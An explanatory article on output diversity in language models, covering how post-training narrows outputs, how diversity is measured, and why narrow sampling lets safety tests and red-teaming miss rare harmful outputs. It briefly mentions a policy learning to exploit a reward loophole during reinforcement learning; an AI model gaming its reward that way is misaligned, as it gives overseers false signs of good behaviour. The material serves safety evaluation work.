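# Output diversity as a safety measure for language models in training, red-teaming and evaluation

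## What output diversity is and why it might matter for safety

Output diversity is how much a language model's outputs differ from one another, whether the model answers one prompt many times or many prompts once each. Much of the research on it concerns creative writing and brainstorming, where users want several ideas and not one idea reworded. It also bears on safety, because developers judge whether a model is safe largely from samples of its outputs, and what they can learn from a hundred samples depends on how wide a range the samples come from. That range usually narrows when developers turn a raw model into an assistant.

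### A model as a distribution over answers

Given a text called the prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In sampling, software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for each prompt x the model assigns a probability to every possible answer y. Researchers call a model seen this way a policy and write it π(y|x). Each answer is one draw from the policy, and a second draw for the same prompt may differ.

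Many of those differences are trivial, such as a changed adjective or a reordered list. We can group outputs that say or do essentially the same thing into modes, and call the outputs that a policy rarely produces its tail. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and a sculptor in 18.4% (some responses offered several metaphors, so the shares overlap). Another 23 comparisons appeared fewer than seven times each. The results combine 15 policies, and much of the tail came from five models that tended to answer with a list of options, but the overall distribution is still a useful example of one dominant mode with a long thin tail.

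The person running a model can often reshape its output distribution without retraining it. Temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the token probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, T = 1 leaves them unchanged, T = 0.5 makes them about 99% and 1%, and T = 2 makes them 75% and 25%. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a chosen total probability such as 0.9 or 0.95. Lowering the temperature makes a rare output rarer, but top-p can make it impossible, in which case a safety test at that setting will miss it no matter how many samples are drawn.

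As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. A test that relies on it examines one answer per prompt and ignores the rest of the distribution. In theory that answer never changes, but Thinking Machines report in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that commercial services still return varying answers at temperature zero. The experiments in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* trace such variation to rounding. A different batch size or graphics processor slightly changes the results of the arithmetic, and in a model that reasons at length, a small early difference can grow into a different chain of reasoning. A few mismatched greedy answers are therefore little evidence of how diverse the model's outputs are. Outside testers may also be unable to set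 the temperature. For example, the AI company Anthropic instructs developers to leave temperature and top-p out of their requests in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

### What post-training does to the distribution

Pretraining teaches a model to predict a large body of text, and the resulting base model can continue a prompt in any of the ways such text might continue. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant in a series of stages, each of which moves probability from some answers to others.

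In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers, which makes similar answers more probable. In preference training, people, or a model standing in for them, mark which of two outputs is better. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons to score new outputs, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more probable. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual objective as the reward model's score minus a penalty that grows as the model being trained drifts from the fine-tuned model it started as. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the model directly on the comparisons.

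When a program can check a model's answers, as with maths problems or code that must pass tests, developers can reward the answers that pass. A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It draws several answers to one prompt and scores each by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so the correct answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and the update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, every score is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. GRPO therefore needs some variation in reward among the answers to a prompt, and this variation tends to shrink as the model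 gets better at the task.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a model family whose developers ran fine-tuning, DPO and a variant of GRPO in sequence and released the model after each stage. Researchers can therefore compare the released models to see which stage reduces diversity the most. Diversity collapse is a large loss of diversity that leaves nearly all the probability on a few modes.

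### Within a prompt, across prompts, between models

"Diverse" can mean several things, and a claim about one may not hold for another. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. To measure diversity within a prompt, they measured the variety in each set of 16 and averaged the results over the prompts. For diversity across prompts, they took one output from each prompt and measured the variety among those outputs.

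A customer-service model that gives one fixed, correct answer to each question has no diversity within a prompt but plenty across prompts. If a model instead draws on the same twenty stock replies whatever the question, its replies vary somewhat when a user repeats a question, but hardly any more when the user asks about something else. A tester who measured diversity only within a prompt would not notice that the replies had stopped depending on the question.

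Neither measurement covers similarity between different models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this separately from repetition within one model, and reported that different models often gave very similar answers to the same open-ended prompt. Two Qwen models returned identical sentences when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. The authors warn that combining several models may add less variety than their number suggests. This matters to a developer who uses one model to attack or grade another and relies on the two having different blind spots.

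Jiang and colleagues call this homogeneity a long-term AI safety risk because human thought could gradually narrow as people read similar outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the published evidence does not establish this effect. Answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, so they look somewhat alike even when their ideas differ, and the original study included no human answers for comparison. This dispute is mostly about culture and creativity. What a developer might miss when testing or training a model is a separate question that depends on simple arithmetic.

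### The chance of seeing a rare output

Call the probability that a policy produces a given kind of output its propensity for that output, p. One draw misses the output with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the output at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an output appears once in a thousand draws on average, a tester has about a 1% chance of seeing it in ten draws and about a 63% chance in a thousand. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 draws.

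| Propensity p | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Diversity collapse changes p in this calculation. When probability concentrates in a few modes, outputs outside them become rarer, and a test of fixed size is less likely to include one. For harmful outputs this rarity is partly good, but a test can miss an output that still occurs in deployment. Suppose training cuts a harmful output from 1 in 1,000 draws to 1 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 draws then has only a 1% chance of finding it, while a service that handles a million such requests would still produce it about ten times.

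The formula assumes one fixed p, and an average over many prompts is a poor substitute. The Olmo 3 base model solved 56% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, on a single attempt. If every problem had had a 56% chance of success on every attempt, sixteen attempts would have solved essentially all of them at least once. Karouzos and colleagues found that the models they tested solved 94 to 97% of the problems within sixteen attempts, so some problems evidently had a chance of success far below the average. Harmful outputs can similarly be common on a few prompts and almost absent from the rest.

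### Why a score for single outputs misses collapse

Diversity is a property of a set of outputs, so a score that takes outputs one at a time cannot measure it, however good the grader is. Suppose a grader scores each story a model writes from 0 to 1. One model writes the same story every time, and that story scores 0.9. Another writes a hundred different stories with equal probability, and each scores 0.9. The two models have the same average and the same full list of scores, even though only the second produces varied stories.

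The rewards used in training are usually scores of exactly this sort. GRPO compares rewards within a group, but each reward still comes from a single output, and two copies of a correct answer earn what two different correct answers would. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, draws the consequence for anyone watching a training run: the reward goes up, each output looks good, and nothing on the usual dashboard distinguishes a collapsed policy from a healthy one. (A per-output score will of course drop if the policy collapses onto a bad answer. The trouble is collapse onto a good one.)

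Bajaj offers an argument, not an experiment, but Karouzos and colleagues measured the pattern in creative writing. A language model acting as judge preferred stories from the fully post-trained Olmo 3 models to stories from the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but semantic diversity, the difference in meaning between outputs, had fallen by 63%. Individual stories had improved, but anyone who looked only at the win rate would have missed the loss of diversity.

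In *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, Pandey (2026) found a similar pattern in a test of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while output diversity collapsed, with a repeat rate of 0.60 by the third weekly window. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a single failure scenario, but it suggests that the problem can continue after training.

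### A safety quantity, or an aid to reading others?

Collapse that a score misses is not necessarily dangerous. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that the value of variation in outputs depends on what the task is for. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should get a range of treatments to consider, but never a dangerous dose, however many times they ask. In the settings that Dhingra classes under safety, the goal is uniformity, so a model should refuse a request for weapon instructions every time, however it is worded.

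Should developers increase output diversity, or keep it above a threshold, because that makes a model safer? Or does diversity only help them interpret other measurements, with neither more nor less of it being safer in general?

One problem for the first view is that a diversity score for a harmful request would not distinguish a policy that always refuses from one that always complies, because both are equally uniform. A defender could reply that a broad policy is safer indirectly, for instance because a developer learns more from watching it train. On the second view, diversity is useful only if knowing it changes what someone concludes from a reward curve or a clean test result. This claim is weaker but still needs evidence, since a measurement that never changes a decision is not worth collecting.

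Output diversity could matter for safety in four places. A reward model learns from comparisons between outputs, and if those outputs cover a narrow range, its scores outside that range may be unreliable. During reinforcement learning, a policy can learn to exploit a loophole, meaning an output that is wrongly given a high reward, only if it produces that output often enough to be rewarded for it. In red-teaming, where people or models attack a system to find harmful behaviour, a thousand attempts may amount to a few attacks repeated with small changes. And an evaluation that draws too few answers per prompt can find no harmful outputs from a policy that will produce them in use.

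## Choosing a measure and a sampling protocol

Measuring diversity requires first deciding what counts as a difference between two outputs. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, separated differences of form (how an answer is worded) from differences of content. They asked crowd workers to write sets of replies to one message, such as a latecomer's question about what they had missed in the first 20 minutes. The replies in one set ranged from "Pretty much everything" to "Nothing, really", so they differed in both form and content. The five replies in another set, including "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful", differed in form but had essentially the same content.

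Diversity of form and diversity of content need separate measures because one can rise while the other falls. During post-training of the Olmo 3 models, wording became more varied and meaning became less varied, and a combined score could have hidden both changes. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also reports low agreement between form-based and content-based measures. Content matters more for most safety questions, since a tester learns little from many wordings of the same refusal.

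### Wording: token entropy and distinct n-grams

Token entropy is the average uncertainty of the policy's choice of the next token. If the candidate tokens at one position have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy at that position is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 choice has about 0.47 bits, and a certain choice has 0 bits. Averaging H over every position in a batch of sampled outputs gives the policy's token entropy. Training software already computes the token probabilities, so a developer can log this average at every step with almost no extra computation. A sudden fall is a useful early warning.

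Token entropy is a poor measure of how much answers differ in content, though, because it weights every position equally. Suppose a policy is equally likely to refuse or comply, and the first token determines the rest of its 100-token answer. Its token entropy averages 0.01 bits per token, even though the two possible answers are opposites. A second policy always refuses but chooses evenly between two synonyms at ten of its 100 positions. Its token entropy is ten times higher, even though its 1,024 possible answers are all wordings of the same refusal.

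An outside tester who cannot see token probabilities can count distinct n-grams instead. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the score is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number. Longer outputs repeat more phrases by chance, which lowers the ratio, so Karouzos and colleagues used a corrected version called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). For T n-grams of which U are different, and a vocabulary of size V,

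EAD = U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

The denominator is the expected number of different items in T random draws from the vocabulary. The correction accounts for length but not paraphrase. "Not much" and "Very little" have no words in common, so they count as entirely different under any n-gram score.

### Meaning: embedding distance and contradiction

An embedding model converts a text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Mean embedding distance, the most common measure of semantic diversity, is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of outputs. Unlike an n-gram count, it can be low when outputs express the same meaning in different words.

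An embedding measure picks up anything that affects the embeddings, including differences in style. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) describes a pilot in which such a measure ranked the model Ernie 4.5 as the clearest outlier in content, but inspection showed that the distance came from the model's verbosity and formatting. An embedding measure can also miss differences in content, which is more worrying for safety. For example, two sets of medical instructions that differ only in the dose can have nearly identical embeddings.

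A classifier trained on natural language inference can catch some of these cases. It estimates the probabilities that one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of outputs, Karouzos and colleagues subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment and averaged the result over both orders. Their score is one minus the average over all pairs. A score near 0 means the outputs all imply one another, a score of 1 means they are logically unrelated, and a score above 1 means contradiction outweighs entailment.

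These classifiers are trained on single sentences, so for longer outputs the researchers compared the first sentence of one with the first sentence of the other, the second with the second, and so on. An extra opening sentence in one output misaligns the pairs. The method does not work for code. A high score is also ambiguous, because a model may contradict itself either because it can express several viewpoints or because it is incoherent, and the researchers could not tell which explained their results.

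### The Vendi score, worked for 16 outputs

Mean embedding distance is hard to interpret on its own, because a value of 0.2 does not correspond to any number of answers. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that estimates the effective number of distinct outputs in a sample. For n outputs, we make an n-by-n table of the similarity between every pair, with 1 for identical outputs and 0 for unrelated ones. We then divide every entry by n and calculate the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which summarise how the similarities cluster. They are never negative and they add up to one, so we can treat them as probabilities and take the exponential of their entropy:

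Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

In simple cases no matrix algebra is necessary. When outputs in different groups are wholly dissimilar (and those within a group identical), the nonzero eigenvalues are just each group's share of the sample, as *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) explains. For 16 outputs:

- If all 16 are identical, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 1. Its entropy is 0, and exp(0) = 1.
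- If they form two unrelated groups of eight, the eigenvalues are 1/2 and 1/2. The entropy is ln 2, and the score is 2.
- If 15 are identical and one is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 15/16 and 1/16. They contribute about 0.061 and 0.173 to the entropy, and exp(0.234) is about 1.26.

The table compares the Vendi score with mean embedding distance and the number of groups, again assuming that any two outputs are either identical or unrelated.

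| 16 outputs | Number of groups | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 and 1 | 2 | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| 8 and 8 | 2 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Four groups of 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Eight groups of 2 | 8 | 0.93 | 8 |
| All unrelated | 16 | 1 | 16 |

Mean distance levels off as the number of groups grows, a weakness that Friedman and Dieng point out. A policy that fell from sixteen answers to four would lose only a fifth of its mean distance but three quarters of its Vendi score.

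The 15-and-1 row matters most for safety. The Vendi score is 1.26 whether 15 outputs are refusals and one is a set of weapon instructions, or 15 are weapon instructions and one is a refusal.

The odd output is even harder to notice with real embeddings, because rewordings of one answer are never quite identical. Sixteen paraphrases with a cosine of 0.9 between every pair score 1.76, so a sample with no second answer can outscore the 15-and-1 sample in the table. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* describes variants based on other Hill numbers, a family of diversity measures from ecology, and some of these give rare groups more weight. The extreme variant counts nonzero eigenvalues, so it would score the 15-and-1 sample as 2. But slight differences in wording normally make every eigenvalue nonzero, so for real text it would return 16 almost every time.

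The odd output also has to be in the sample. If a policy gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, 16 draws miss it with probability 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. If the policy does this on every prompt and otherwise repeats itself exactly, its Vendi score averaged over many prompts will be about 1.04, compared with 1 for a policy that never gives the rare answer, and no one would notice that difference in practice. A diversity score therefore reflects a policy's main modes and almost nothing of its tail. To find rare harmful outputs, a tester has to look for them directly and draw far more samples, about 300 per prompt for a 95% chance of seeing a 1% mode.

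### Counting functionally distinct answers

Distances measure how much outputs differ, but often a developer just wants to know how many different answers a policy gives. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two outputs as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one.

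The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier. To score a policy, they draw ten outputs for a prompt and go through them in order. The classifier compares each new output with a random member of every existing group. The output joins a group if it matches that member, and otherwise starts a new group. The score, distinct-k, is the number of groups among k outputs.

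A count of distinct answers gives a rare answer full weight if it appears, so 16 samples split 15 to 1 between two answers score 2. An 8 to 8 split also scores 2, so the count would not change if a policy went from an even split to giving one answer almost every time. This is a good reason to report a Vendi score as well.

On the 100 pairs held out for testing, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. That is respectable for a single comparison, but each count depends on many. If the classifier wrongly separated equivalent outputs 21% of the time, and its errors were independent, ten rewordings of one answer would form about two groups on average. A count of 2 may therefore not indicate more diversity than a count of 1. The definition also needs adapting for safety work. A tester would want to know that a second set of dangerous instructions describes another method, even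 if a user might gain nothing from it.

Parikh avoided the classifier by asking for answers so short that a program can compare them exactly. Prompts such as "Name a tree" came with an instruction to reply in one word, and each of 105 models answered each prompt up to eight times. Dividing the number of different answers by the number of samples gives a measure of diversity within a prompt that takes little compute and avoids the errors an embedding model could introduce. It is less clear how well this measure carries over to longer answers. Parikh also ranked the models by how unusual their answers were compared with those of the other models, and removing the one-word instruction produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.58 with the original.

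### Scores from a base model's log-probabilities

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) uses a separate base model to detect repetition. The base model receives the prompt and then the outputs in sequence, and assigns a probability to each output given the ones before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the output's surprise, which the researchers divide by the output's length in bytes. If the outputs keep repeating an idea, later ones become easier to predict and their surprise falls. The researchers average the last output's surprise over many random orderings to get aₙ.

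Random characters are also hard to predict, so the final score is C × aₙ, where C is a coherence term. C equals 2 raised to the power −h, where h is the average surprise per byte when the base model reads each output on its own. C is around 0.6 for fluent text and close to 0 for random characters.

In one test, the researchers built sets of ten outputs and scored them with Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model. When all ten paraphrased the same text, surprise fell from 0.80 to 0.16 bits per byte and the score was 0.09. When they came from five kinds of text, such as recipes, poems and code, surprise fell only to 0.31 and the score was 0.19. Random characters scored 0.05. These scores are what one would want, but five kinds of scrambled text scored 0.29, and a mixture of coherent and incoherent outputs scored highest, at 0.41. A policy that began to produce some gibberish during training could appear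 to be getting more diverse.

A base model may detect a pattern across many outputs, such as a shared template, that comparing two embeddings at a time would miss. The researchers expect this but have not tested it. Scores from different base models are not comparable, and neither are scores from different numbers of outputs, because surprise keeps falling as the base model processes more examples.

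### How well the measures match human judgement

Khoriaty and colleagues tested their score on McDiv, a dataset by Tevet and Berant. Workers wrote five different continuations of a text, then paraphrased one of them five times. A good measure of content diversity should distinguish the two kinds of set. The table shows how many sets each measure classified correctly at its best cut-off, where guessing would get about half right.

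| Measure | Completing a three-word opening | Replying to a comment | Ending a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 74.6% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Mean embedding distance | 89.7% | 83.0% | 86.7% |
| Base-model score (C × aₙ) | 84.6% | 72.4% | 71.7% |

Mean embedding distance did best on all three tasks, and the base-model score beat distinct n-grams on only one. Khoriaty and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results on this benchmark, so the results may overstate how well it works. But they also found that workers tended to paraphrase the workers' own more dramatic endings, which puts a measure based on surprise at a disadvantage.

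These results seem to conflict with *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026), which compared 21 embedding-based measures and recommends against mean embedding distance. The paper tested whether each measure correctly ranked datasets of 10,000 items, built to differ in the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread among them, or how far apart the categories were. On Wikipedia sentences, the average correlation with the true order was 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which is calculated from a network linking the embeddings, and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean embedding distance did worse than both, although it improved with a different embedding model.

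The two studies test measures on different tasks. In McDiv, a measure has to tell whether five short texts contain one idea or several, which mean distance can evidently do. In the study by Su and colleagues, it has to make finer distinctions among many categories, where the flattening in the Vendi table becomes a problem. Neither study tested the Vendi score on small sets written by people, so the case for using it on 16 outputs rests mainly on its mathematical properties. Reporting both mean distance and the Vendi score is sensible and takes no extra work, but if both are computed from the same embeddings, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

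Human raters judged diversity of content better than every automatic measure Tevet and Berant tried in 2020. Embedding models have improved since then, but it is still worth having people read a sample of the response sets. Tevet and Berant also found that raters give badly written sets lower diversity scores unless told to ignore quality, and that they struggle with more than ten responses at a time.

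A reasonable combination is to log token entropy throughout training and, at each saved checkpoint, calculate EAD for diversity of wording, the Vendi score for diversity of meaning, and the number of functionally distinct answers. A quality score should accompany these measures, because random sentences score as diverse on most of them.

### The sampling protocol

The prompts should include many that have several good answers. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 such prompts, which ask for random choices, loosely specified facts, creative writing or opinions. They selected another 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. For safety, a developer would add requests the model should always refuse, and report those results separately because the goal there is uniform refusal. The set should stay fixed and out of the training data for as long as developers want to compare checkpoints.

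The number of samples per prompt must also stay fixed, because a Vendi score cannot exceed the number of samples and a count of distinct answers tends to rise as samples are added. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 samples for each of about 500 prompts in most tasks, or about 8,000 per task for each model. A developer with a larger budget will usually get a more precise average by adding prompts than by adding samples per prompt, because extra samples don't reduce the error that comes from variation between prompts.

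The same problem is harder to notice when a developer compares only the correct answers to see whether training removed errors or useful variety. On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right and the final reasoning model about 15. A Vendi score has a higher maximum over 15 answers than over eight, so a fair comparison uses the same number of correct answers from each model.

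Temperature and top-p should be identical for every checkpoint. When Karouzos and colleagues moved the Olmo 3 base model from its recommended settings to the ones they used for all models, its mean embedding distance fell by 11% on average, and by about a third on one set of coding problems. A temperature of 1 without top-p is the natural choice for studying the policy itself, because it leaves the probabilities unaltered. A second run at the settings planned for deployment shows the diversity users will get. Parikh warns that providers of hosted models do not apply the requested temperature uniformly.

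Tevet and Berant concluded that settings such as temperature mostly change the form of the outputs. Raising the temperature could therefore restore a low distinct n-gram score without bringing back the lost answers.

Every diversity score needs a baseline, and the most useful one for a reinforcement learning run is the checkpoint it starts from. Comparing with the original base model is also informative, but the prompt format may differ as well as the weights. Khoriaty and colleagues, for example, prompted a base model in plain text and the fine-tuned models in a chat format. It also helps to score the baseline twice with fresh samples, because the gap between the two scores shows how much change to expect from chance alone.

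Output length matters because training often changes it. Karouzos and colleagues report that length did not predict diversity, but they compared averages for different tasks, so longer answers from a later checkpoint might still shift its score. Khoriaty and colleagues cut all the responses to a prompt to the length of the shortest, and then had to discard 111 of 300 prompts because the shortest response was under 50 bytes. On safety prompts this rule would discard many plain refusals, since "I can't help with that" is only 22 bytes long. It is better to report scores for both full and shortened outputs, as Khoriaty and colleagues did, and to be suspicious of any change that appears in only one. For models that reason before answering, the developer also has to decide whether to measure the reasoning or, like Karouzos and colleagues, only the final answer.

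Finally, the interval around an average should come from resampling prompts. Sixteen answers to one question tend to be similar, so treating 8,000 outputs as independent observations would make the result look far too precise. The developer calculates the change in score for each prompt, draws a new set of prompts at random with replacement, and averages the changes. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of those averages forms the interval. Resampling the outputs within each prompt in the same way would create exact duplicates and bias the diversity score downward. The interval covers random variation in the choice of prompts and in the sampled outputs, but not errors in the embedding model, so a developer should repeat any important comparison with a second embedding model.

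## Finding where training removes diversity

The remedy for low output diversity depends on which training stage caused it, and a diversity score for the finished model does not identify that stage. If narrow fine-tuning data caused the loss, for instance, changing the reinforcement learning algorithm may accomplish little. Mathematical analysis of the usual training objective predicts part of the pattern of diversity loss, but finding the rest requires comparing checkpoints, because real runs stop before the optimum and often start from a policy that an earlier stage has already narrowed.

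### The optimum of KL-regularised training

In the usual objective of preference-based reinforcement learning, the penalty for drift is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy π and a reference policy π_ref, normally the model at the start of the stage. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total, so the expression in square brackets must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

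π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

For any two answers a and b, it follows that

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Two equally rewarded answers therefore keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy. If answer a's reward is 0.1 higher than answer b's, the ratio of a's probability to b's grows by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.05 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. If the reference policy gave each answer half the probability, b's probability would fall to about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.01, and a test of 1,000 draws would have a 4% chance of including it.

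*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that under common settings, the correct solution to the training objective is a collapsed one. One such setting is a small β, the weight on the KL penalty. When β is 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 between two outputs multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000. That gap need not reflect a real difference in quality. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) notes that a slight majority among annotators can produce one.

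The other setting is a reward that scores all correct answers equally. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by one method 60% of the time and by a second method 6% of the time, and gets it wrong the remaining 34%. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy almost never answers wrongly, and it uses the two methods about 91% and 9% of the time. The ratio between them is still 10 to 1, and lowering β further would not change it. The optimum looks collapsed because the reference policy already favoured one method.

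In that example, training removed errors without changing the mix of correct answers. If correct answers also become more alike during a real training run, there must be another cause, such as differences in reward among them or the way the run approaches its optimum.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because any answer with nonzero probability under the reference policy also has nonzero probability under the optimal policy. That is true, but a tester who draws 1,000 samples is unlikely to see an answer with a probability of 1 in 22,000.

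*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward. The KL penalty opposes this pressure, but some runs, including those for Olmo 3, omit it. Without the penalty, any mixture of the top-scoring answers is optimal, including a single answer on its own, so the details of learning determine which mixture the policy ends up with.

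*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) describes one way training can reduce diversity. A language model converts the text so far into a vector of features and uses it to score every possible next token. In two small models, the vectors for different samples had average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66, so they pointed in broadly similar directions. When this happens, one component of each update mostly raises the probability of the sampled tokens that were rewarded, even in unrelated contexts. Tokens that are already likely are sampled most often, so they receive most of the reinforcement. The analysis doesn't establish how much of the total loss of diversity this explains, because a second component of the update can behave differently.

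### Raters who prefer familiar text

Exact ties are less common when people do the judging. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes that raters favour text that feels familiar, and that this typicality bias breaks ties in favour of the most conventional answer. Leaving out a noise term, the paper models the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, the log-probability under a base model measures how typical the answer is, and α is the strength of the bias.

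To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

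Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor varies. Its exponent is above 1, so it sharpens the distribution as a low temperature would. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and a 3-to-1 ratio becomes 9 to 1. A smaller β raises the exponent, so a weak KL penalty amplifies the raters' bias along with everything else in the reward. Even a reward model that predicted the raters' preferences perfectly would reproduce their bias.

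The evidence that the bias exists is better than the evidence about its size. The HelpSteer estimate uses average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so one can't insert 0.57 directly into the exponent. Two equally correct responses may also differ in clarity, and the clearer one could be both more probable and more helpful. Some of the measured α may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for clarity.

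### Following Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Early studies disagreed about which training stage reduces diversity. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced diversity in summarisation but made no meaningful difference in instruction following. Later papers attributed repetitive stories to DPO and repetitive reasoning to supervised fine-tuning. Because the studies used different models and tasks, it was hard to tell whether the training method explained the disagreement.

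Karouzos and colleagues reduced this problem by staying within one family. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, which included summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about contested values, and drew 16 samples per prompt. Apart from the base model, the checkpoints belong to three lines:

- Think models reason at length before they answer. Their fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
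- Instruct models answer directly. Their fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model, and used about 2.2 million examples from several sources with the reasoning removed. DPO and reinforcement learning followed here too.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. There are six, which differ in what earned a reward and in how long training lasted.

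The table shows average semantic diversity after each stage, as a share of the base model's. The measure is mean embedding distance.

| After this stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on two teachers' reasoning | 38% | 38% (same checkpoint) |
| Fine-tuning on several sources | not used | 62% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

The 38% loss reported for Instruct fine-tuning is relative to the base model. Relative to the checkpoint where that stage began, fine-tuning produced a gain of 24 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning therefore produced both the largest fall and the largest rise in the table, so the method alone cannot explain the loss.

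The training data are a more plausible explanation, because two related teachers supply a narrow range of answers to learn from. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers to use more teachers when they want diverse outputs. But no run varied only the number of teachers. The two datasets also differed in whether they included reasoning and in the kinds of task they covered, and retraining a collapsed model may have its own effects.

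DPO reduced diversity by 23 points in the Instruct line but by only four in the Think line, perhaps because Think had little diversity left by then. Reinforcement learning then raised diversity by four points in Think and lowered it by five in Instruct, although both lines used the same algorithm. These averages cover tasks with very different results. On GSM8K, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

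The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but most of them had not learned much. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Their diversity is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless without the earlier stages.

One code-trained variant solved about two thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, while the base model solved under 20%. The variant's mean embedding distance was 0.44, compared with 0.41 for the base model, so reinforcement learning can evidently teach a skill without reducing overall diversity.

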